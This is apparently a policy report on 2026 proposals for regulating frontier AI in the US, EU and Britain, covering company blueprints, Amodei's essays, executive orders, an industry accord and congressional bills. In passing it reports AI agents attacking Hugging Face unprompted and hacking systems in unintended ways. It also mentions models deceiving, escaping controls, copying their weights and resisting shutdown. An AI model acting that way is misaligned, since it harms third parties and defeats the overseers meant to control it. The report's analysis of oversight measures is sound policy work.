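In that statement Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI-accelerated development required "more than voluntary commitments". According to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, he wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December. The rules would depend on what a model can do and apply only to the few companies that build the most powerful ones. They would include common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. OpenAI also wanted developers to agree on voluntary standards and governments to coordinate internationally, including on what would justify slowing or stopping development of systems that nobody could adequately secure.

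OpenAI may also have moved towards supporting a power to block models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's requests. The word "gates" suggests that a model could be blocked, which would go further than the advisory test of June. But OpenAI named no federal bill, and as Diario TI points out, Congress would still have to decide how much authority the assessors had.

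OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against. SB 813 and AB 1405 concern AI auditors, SB 1119 would require child-safety audits of companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would make companies that synthesise DNA screen out dangerous sequences. This was a real change for a company that had opposed separate state rules, but OpenAI risked little, because three of the four bills place their duties mainly on auditors, DNA companies or the state itself. The two bills on auditors became law on the day of OpenAI's statement, so the endorsement came too late to help them.

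OpenAI said that the rules should not restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. This is hard to reconcile with a system based on capabilities. If an open model became as capable as a model that OpenAI had to submit for testing, it would be at least as dangerous, and its developer could not withdraw it. The exemption makes sense only as long as open models remain much less capable than the models that must be tested. That month OpenAI also backed a measure that would require AI companies to submit their technology to outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

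### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This was a personal forecast, and he didn't show how he arrived at it.

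He also said he had not supported the calls for a pause in 2023 because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about controlling advanced AI, so he did not see what anyone would have done with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Models in 2026 could deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could learn a lot from them, and he thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is a reasonable answer to the demand for an immediate pause in 2023, but a weaker one to OpenAI's founders, who proposed that year that the leading projects might agree to limit how fast capability grew. Such a limit could have been ready by the time it was useful.

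Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access to its work, close to what an employee has. He suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as one such team. These embedded evaluators would check that the company kept its promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trained models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI followed.

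He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law, for example, often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. He also wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying that they complied.

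Embedded evaluators would help to solve the problem that Anthropic had described in June, since developers could slow down with more confidence if independent people inside each rival confirmed that it was doing the same. The evaluators would not slow anything down by themselves, and they could not confirm a slowdown at a Chinese developer that refused to admit them.

### A draft bill in October

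In October a draft federal bill leaked, which put Anthropic on the defensive, according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, appears to mean the same draft when he refers to the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that the industry wrote it. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

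If Bullock is right about what the draft contained, it was weaker than most of what Anthropic had proposed in public. One option in the June framework, for example, would have let an agency forbid new deployments because a developer had not published its evaluations, even without any sign of imminent harm.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still thought that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits were great and he believed that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would discover that he was wrong. Amodei also does not say whether he would support a pause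 that included every country. In June, Anthropic had said that it would expect to pause if the other leading developers verifiably did too. Amodei's later statement that a pause is undesirable makes it less clear whether that still holds.

His legislation would begin by requiring developers to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and, as in California, when they release it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would also have to make serious incidents public. The earlier assessments matter because a model could escape its controls or help to build a more dangerous successor before any customer has used it. But nobody can test a model at the start of training, so the developer would have to predict its abilities from its size and from earlier models. Thezvi also doubts that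 the law could stop a reluctant company from writing an assessment that meets the requirements but reveals very little.

Government, or private testers it authorised, would test the models and audit the developers. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, officials could stop the developer from releasing it, training it or using it internally. In Anthropic's June framework, the powers to block or restrict a model covered only its deployment, so extending them to training and internal use was a large step in less than six months. It also brought Amodei back towards his 2023 Senate testimony, in which he wanted models to pass tests at regular points during training.

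Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted voluntarily, would become compulsory. Someone working inside a company can see whether the company follows its procedures throughout the year, whereas a formal test shows how a model behaves on one occasion. Thezvi reports that the companies were already withholding full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. A law would therefore have to specify which secrets an evaluator may see.

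The newest idea was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After finishing a frontier model much more capable than earlier ones, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. This would give researchers time to study the model before it influenced its successor. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself.

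The wait would limit how many generations of models a developer could build in a year, but each could still be far more capable than the last. If a developer had to wait 60 days before using each model to help build the next, it could build at most about six generations a year, or about four with a 90-day wait. Training time would reduce these numbers further. A developer might also avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, unless the law added them together. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and argued that Amodei's plan would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically, Common Dreams reports.

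Under Amodei's remaining principle, a model that reached a certain level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and officials could halt its training or deployment if it did not. For example, if a model could find and exploit flaws in banking software without help, the law might require its developer to show that foreign spies could not steal the weights. Officials would have to prove only that the required protection was missing, not that the model was about to cause a disaster. This would also pace AI without fixing a speed, because companies could advance only as fast as their safeguards allowed.

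This works only if someone knows when a model has crossed a threshold. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This objection applies to both the thresholds and the tests, but less to the waiting period, which requires officials to notice a large gain in capability but not to judge whether the model is safe.

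Amodei wanted any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states "free to go further in most areas". This was simpler than Anthropic's position in June, which allowed Congress to override state rules on specific tasks in exchange for a strong federal law. It differed much more from OpenAI's June blueprint, which would have barred states from passing stricter laws on the same frontier risks.

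He also wanted to keep existing liability law. A company that failed to take reasonable care would pay for the resulting harm in proportion to its fault, even if it had obeyed every AI regulation. But he did not think lawsuits alone would make AI safe. Thezvi agreed on both points, because in his view the threat of lawsuits does not give companies strong enough incentives.

### Where the developers disagree

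Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can decide for itself when a model is not ready, so an agreement is unnecessary. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to verify what happens in a rival's data centre or ask competition authorities for permission.

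Amodei would reply that a company that waits alone loses customers and staff to those that do not. But Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so companies can tolerate some delay. Six weeks is far less than the one or two years Amodei hoped to gain, though, and a company would take a much larger risk by waiting that long alone.

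Google, Microsoft and xAI also made proposals in 2026. Common Dreams judged Amodei's November outline more detailed than theirs or OpenAI's, and more explicit about limits on developers. By December, the companies that wanted federal law disagreed most sharply over whether officials should be able to stop a model and whether states should be able to demand more. The table compares the main proposals on those points.

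| Proposal | Who would act | What triggers action | Could government block a model? | Would state laws survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI, auditors and certified assessors | The planned release of a highly capable model | No | Not on the same frontier risks |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Independent evaluators and a government agency | A breach of the rules, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Yes, perhaps only through a court | Yes, unless Congress passed an equally strict law, and then with narrow exceptions |
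| OpenAI's statement, September | Congress and independent assessors | A model's capabilities | Unclear: OpenAI asked for "gates" but did not say who could close them | Unclear, though OpenAI backed four California bills |
| Amodei's three-part plan, September | Embedded evaluators, developers and governments | Continuous access for evaluators; the limits on progress were still to be agreed | Not specified | Not specified |
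| Industry draft, October, as Bullock describes it | Government | Imminent catastrophic harm | Only in that case | Some would not |
| Amodei's five principles, November | A government agency, authorised testers and embedded evaluators | The start of training, internal use or release; a large gain in capability; missing safeguards | Yes, including during training and internal use | Yes, in most areas |

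## What did the US federal government do after the warnings of 2026?

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted no law on the safety of frontier models, so nothing the companies proposed that year had become a federal requirement. President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to show the government their models, and he and six executives had signed a pledge that the companies would arrange to be audited. Members of Congress had introduced several bills, some stricter than anything a developer had asked for. In June the government stopped one company's models without a new law.

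### The order of 2 June

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mainly about cyber defence. It required agencies to protect federal networks and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and fix software flaws together. It also required the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Only section 3 deals with frontier developers. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to write a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could

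- ask whether its model was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- help to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model next.

Under the order, companies can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, who get it before the public does. The government could therefore have the model for more than a month before the public gets it. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as the period before a broader release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that offered two days would still be taking part. Section 3 gives nobody the power to delay a model that does badly on the test, which covers only cyberattacks and not biological weapons or loss of control.

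The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits how officials may read the section, but it does not affect their powers under other laws and could not stop Congress from creating a licence. News reports have treated it as a ban on licensing, which overstates its legal effect. As policy, though, Trump was clearly rejecting the licensing that Altman had asked the Senate for in 2023, an idea Altman had dropped by then.

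### What prompted the order

The order appeared on the same day as OpenAI's blueprint, two days before Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and eight days before Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so none of these publications can have caused it.

Trump planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but called it off, saying he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", according to the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) likewise attributes the delay to concern about American competitiveness. Particle.news' *Trump Orders Voluntary 30-Day Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that one draft allowed 90 days for review, and that doubts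 about Anthropic's Mythos model shaped the policy.

Particle.news summarises other outlets' reporting, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the contents of the order fit its account. Mythos was known above all for finding software flaws, and the order deals with software flaws and puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models matter. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) also links the order to growing attention to what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore probably influenced the order by building such a model and telling the public how dangerous it was. The White House could act on that claim about danger without accepting that the law was lagging.

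### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The same month, the government went much further and made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. AFP does not give the legal basis for the suspension. The administration had already banned the company from the Pentagon in February.

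The episode complicates the debate about whether the government should be able to block a model, because it had already blocked at least one. A statute would settle when officials may block a model, what they have to prove and whether a company can appeal. The episode is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic's warnings gave the company a friendly hearing at the White House.

### September: alarm in Congress, refusal at the White House

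Congress became alarmed a few days before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. On 9 September Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a federal AI agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* attributes the concern largely to an Anthropic researcher who resigned and publicly warned that AI companies were building systems they would not be able to control.

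Ted Cruz, who had tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, now said "This is scary stuff" on daytime television. He and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar hoped to advance a bill she was writing that would require developers to test models with government experts for nuclear and biological dangers.

Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. Axios reported that he thought AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. He later called the people who wanted to slow AI down "negative forces". However, he had earlier spoken in favour of "kill switches", which would let people shut down an AI system that behaves dangerously. Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mostly deferred to the White House.

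A group of Democrats asked Johnson to keep the House in session until it passed AI safeguards. He replied that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China" (Formosa Deportiva, *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, 2026). He then planned to send members home until after the November elections.

Amodei shares the premise of Johnson's argument, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The argument is strongest against a speed limit that applies only to American companies, and much weaker against incident reports or audits, which would take a large developer some staff time and hardly change its position against a Chinese rival. Johnson also objected to haste, but by then more than three years had passed since Altman's first hearing before Congress.

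Some senators no longer expected much of Congress. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who used to work in technology, told AP that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, answered a question about AI by asking whether Congress had balanced a budget.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "conspiracy" remark, Trump and six executives signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits itself to four "layers of controls and audits":

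- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their agents had done this. The accord contains no commitment to slow down, so its wording reflects those incidents more clearly than it reflects the calls for a slowdown.

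The accord has no legal force either, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It sets no deadline or penalty and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, does not create a common auditor or a single way of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor, who reports to the company's board, and nobody has to publish the findings or show them to the government. As in Illinois, a company with weak controls could still pass.

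The accord includes a board committee and a regular outside check on safety controls, neither of which companies had promised Biden in 2023. But it leaves out their 2023 promises to publish their systems' capabilities and limits and to share information about risks with governments. Amazon and Microsoft had signed in 2023. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, attended the White House meeting in 2026 but did not sign the accord.

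*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg was more hopeful, writing that it was a significant step for the leaders of every major American lab to commit to several layers of audits and reviews (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). He has a point, since xAI had released a model without even a safety report in July 2025. Trump also signed a statement that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", a somewhat softer position than two weeks earlier, when he had rejected guardrails.

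In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to the embedded evaluators he had proposed in September. But the accord requires only an outside evaluator, not an embedded one. Someone who visits once a year and reads what the company provides would meet the requirement.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. The name change placed no duty on developers, but a later law might use the definition to decide which systems it covers.

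### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

Trump said at the signing that he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and he was also considering a ten-member committee on AI safety. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. A president can't let such a body license models or fine developers unless Congress has already granted that power, so the force's influence would depend on existing laws and the companies' cooperation.

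On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can already demand documents and take a company to court for deceiving the public, which sometimes includes breaking a public promise, but it cannot make a company test a model before releasing it. The inquiry was therefore more likely to have legal consequences for developers than anything else the executive branch did that autumn. According to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so neither that disclosure nor Amodei's September essay can have started it.

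### Representative Obernolte's two texts

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft for public comment, which they have not yet formally introduced. Later that month Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan as co-author. The two are separate texts, though people sometimes treat them as one, and only the FRONTIER Act is a bill. Because they share the same authors and both include outside audits and incident reports, the FRONTIER Act probably grew out of the safety part of the draft.

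The draft's main duties would apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They would have to publish a safety framework, as in California, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in danger. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that licensed auditors would check every six months whether a developer was following its framework, with full access to its records, staff and systems. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would become a permanent agency with $300 million over three years. A developer that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million, however long the violation lasts.

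In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office called this "federalizing" the laws. Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. The audits and transparency rules would expire after three years, together with the broadest limits on states. This partly addresses the critics' concern, because states would not be left powerless after the federal rules ended.

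This bargain resembles the one OpenAI proposed in its blueprint two days earlier. The blueprint cannot have been the source of the draft, because the draft is 269 pages long and could not have been written in two days. OpenAI may have influenced the draft in private, or it may have known what the draft would say and endorsed most of it in advance.

The FRONTIER Act would create an emergency power that OpenAI's blueprint lacked. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". By mid-November the bill had eleven co-sponsors from both parties.

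### Reviews by the NSA

The American AI Security Act comes closest to licensing. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November, almost two months after Gottheimer announced it. The House referred it to two committees. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial change. The developer would also have to provide information about how it trained, tested and planned to deploy the model. The NSA would check whether the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

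The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30. In general, the developer could then release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government failed to finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

Gottheimer's bill would make Trump's June scheme mandatory and extend it beyond cyberattacks. It resembles the test in OpenAI's blueprint, including the rule on missed deadlines, so Khan's objection to that rule applies to the bill too. But the bill would take the final decision away from the developer, where OpenAI wanted it to stay.

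Anthropic's June framework relied mainly on independent evaluators for testing, but Gottheimer argued that outside testers, while useful, have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace the government. His argument is strong for biological and nuclear weapons, since some of the information needed to judge a model's answer is secret. It is weaker for loss of control, where most of the expertise is outside government.

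### Bans and kill switches

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both chambers. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal agency to protect the public. Its computing threshold is 10^25 operations, as in Anthropic's framework and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic would use the threshold to decide whose models need testing, so the bill and Anthropic's framework could cover many of the same companies but treat them very differently.

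The bill's definition of superintelligence is unusual. According to Crowell & Moring, it includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Models had arguably shown the first two abilities by the summer of 2026, in Anthropic's coding tests and in the attack on Hugging Face. If a system had to meet only some of the criteria, the permanent ban might cover models already on sale.

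Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, planned to promote an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required a shutdown capability. Two other bills, one by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy and one by Trahan, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them.

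### How the bills compare with what the companies wanted

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill, and Politico obtained the text. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Under the draft, no other federal agency could suspend a model.

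The federal government had made Anthropic suspend its models four months earlier, so the company had an obvious reason to want that last rule. The rule can also be defended on principle, since a judge can protect a company from officials who dislike it. But a court might need days or weeks to decide, and the draft would apply only when the danger was imminent.

The table compares the draft and the main congressional proposals with what the companies had said in public.

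| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Closest company proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | No blocking power reported | OpenAI's June blueprint | Audits twice a year instead of once, and limits on states that expire |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Amodei's November principles | Requires an imminent catastrophic risk, where Amodei would act on any unacceptable one |
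| American AI Security Act | In effect the NSA, through its recommendations | OpenAI's June blueprint | The developer cannot ignore the recommendations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The law itself | None | No company supported a ban |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Anthropic's June framework, which allowed limits on models already in use | Acts after a catastrophic incident |
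| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Anthropic's June framework | Fewer grounds for acting |

Members of Congress proposed a broad power to stop AI models before the companies did. In June Obernolte proposed letting the government halt development and internal use, but Anthropic's framework from the same month did not. Amodei did not ask for a similar power until 30 November, and in the meantime his company promoted a draft with a narrower power than the one already in Obernolte's bill. In October Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. By the end of November he was much harsher, and said he did not believe Anthropic had written such a permissive bill by accident.

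Anthropic and members of Congress also disagreed about state laws. Anthropic's draft bill would have replaced state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic had welcomed or supported. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) cautions that the draft was early and private, so Anthropic may not have regarded it as final. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft put the company's June framework into legal form, but in June the company had wanted state laws to stand unless the federal law was at least as strict.

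Trahan, by contrast, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She also wanted more incident reporting, and disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Her changes resemble Amodei's November principles on state laws and OpenAI's blueprint on measuring self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

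### How Washington answered Amodei

Members of Congress replied to Amodei's September essay mostly by asking for more. Khanna told him it did not go "nearly far enough". According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), he wanted a ban on self-improving AI, and criminal as well as civil liability for developers whose systems break the law. Lieu thanked Amodei for his leadership but asked him to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, responded by demanding that OpenAI withdraw GPT-6 Astra from public use if the company could not guarantee safety.

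Lieu's question exposed a gap in Amodei's plan. An embedded evaluator can report that a company is losing control of a model, but the report helps only if the company can still switch the model off.

The November essay got a similar response. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote that night, according to Common Dreams (2026), pointing to the ban he had proposed with Sanders. In the conservative National Review, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Amodei was therefore asking for more than Republican leaders had been willing to consider in September and much less than progressive Democrats wanted. His outline was closest to the revised version of Trahan's bill, which she had begun writing before he published the outline.

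### What the new majorities promised

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and would take control on 3 January 2027. Many of their promises concerned investigations, which need only a committee majority and a subpoena. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collected dozens of such statements about technology companies. Democrats and outside groups signalled that they would examine, among many other subjects, whether AI companies had disclosed their safety incidents.

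Their plans for legislation were less settled. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senator Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost a challenge to Chuck Schumer for the party leadership on 1 December, and Schumer had not said what he thought of the idea. A new bipartisan House caucus of more than two dozen members planned to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly after incidents.

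Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, won a seat in the House. He promised federal safety standards with independent checks, fines for violations and protection for whistleblowers. These standards would be stricter than SB 53 as enacted.

Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes will lapse and have to be reintroduced. OpenAI had asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December, but that looked very unlikely. In the new Congress, Democrats would have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support them. If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate joining the Democrats. A bill to halt or ban advanced AI would have great difficulty getting that many Republican votes. Trump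 might not veto a bill requiring audits and incident reports, since he had signed an accord suggesting that such steps might one day become law.

In early December, restrictions on computer chip exports were the AI measure most likely to pass soon. Lau and colleagues report that both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding them to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Anthropic had asked for tighter export controls in 2025, and Amodei repeated the request in September. But the new momentum came from a scandal at Nvidia that began in late October and was unrelated to his essays.

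## Have the warnings moved governments outside the United States?

Other governments heard the same warnings as the US government, often from the same people. By December 2026 the EU could make a developer withdraw a model, Britain still had no law on frontier AI, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Such different results suggest that the warnings were not the main cause of policy.

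### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Act states them only in general terms, so the Commission asked independent experts to work out the details in a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign the Code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show this some other way.

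The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models that pose systemic risk. Their developers must write a risk framework and test for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must usually let outsiders test the model too. Developers have two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five to report a serious security breach (which includes a model copying its own weights elsewhere), and up to fifteen for some other harms.

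Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the Act. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

The developers influenced how the Code works more than whether it exists. They attended dedicated workshops with the drafters, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access, and the safety chapter resembles the frameworks several of them had already published. But the duties come from a law negotiators agreed in December 2023, after OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules.

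On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at a software company, is right that Article 55 of the Act contains no "red button". However, Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

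This is close to the power Amodei asked American legislators for in June 2026, but the EU adopted it and set the date in 2024, so the timing is a coincidence. The EU's power is also narrower than the one he proposed in November, because it applies to models on the European market and would not let the EU stop a training run in California.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The EU also postponed another part of the Act just before it was due to apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The law also added a ban on AI tools for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

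Mistral had asked for a longer delay. In July 2025 its chief executive and more than forty other heads of European companies called for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models. Kaplan said Meta shared their concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the letter, and both announced that month that they would sign the Code. The Commission proposed the Omnibus four months later.

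Mistral and its allies got a shorter delay than they wanted for the high-risk duties and no delay for the general-purpose rules. Their letter came before the proposal, but this is weak evidence of influence, because the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late and several governments also wanted a delay.

The EU was thus relaxing its timetable while the warnings grew stronger, but it kept to its schedule for the rules on dangerous capabilities, which the warnings of 2026 mostly concerned. A developer that says law is falling behind AI in general has less reason to welcome the delay. For example, someone unfairly rejected by hiring software in 2027 may lack protections that the EU had promised for 2026.

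### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models before it won the July 2024 election. The new government repeated the promise in its first King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, but then kept delaying the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration first. The government's 7 September 2026 update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill.

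By then Labour had changed prime ministers, with Andy Burnham taking office in July 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Britain also has limited power over the companies, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and the AI Security Institute (AISI) can test a model before release only if its developer cooperates.

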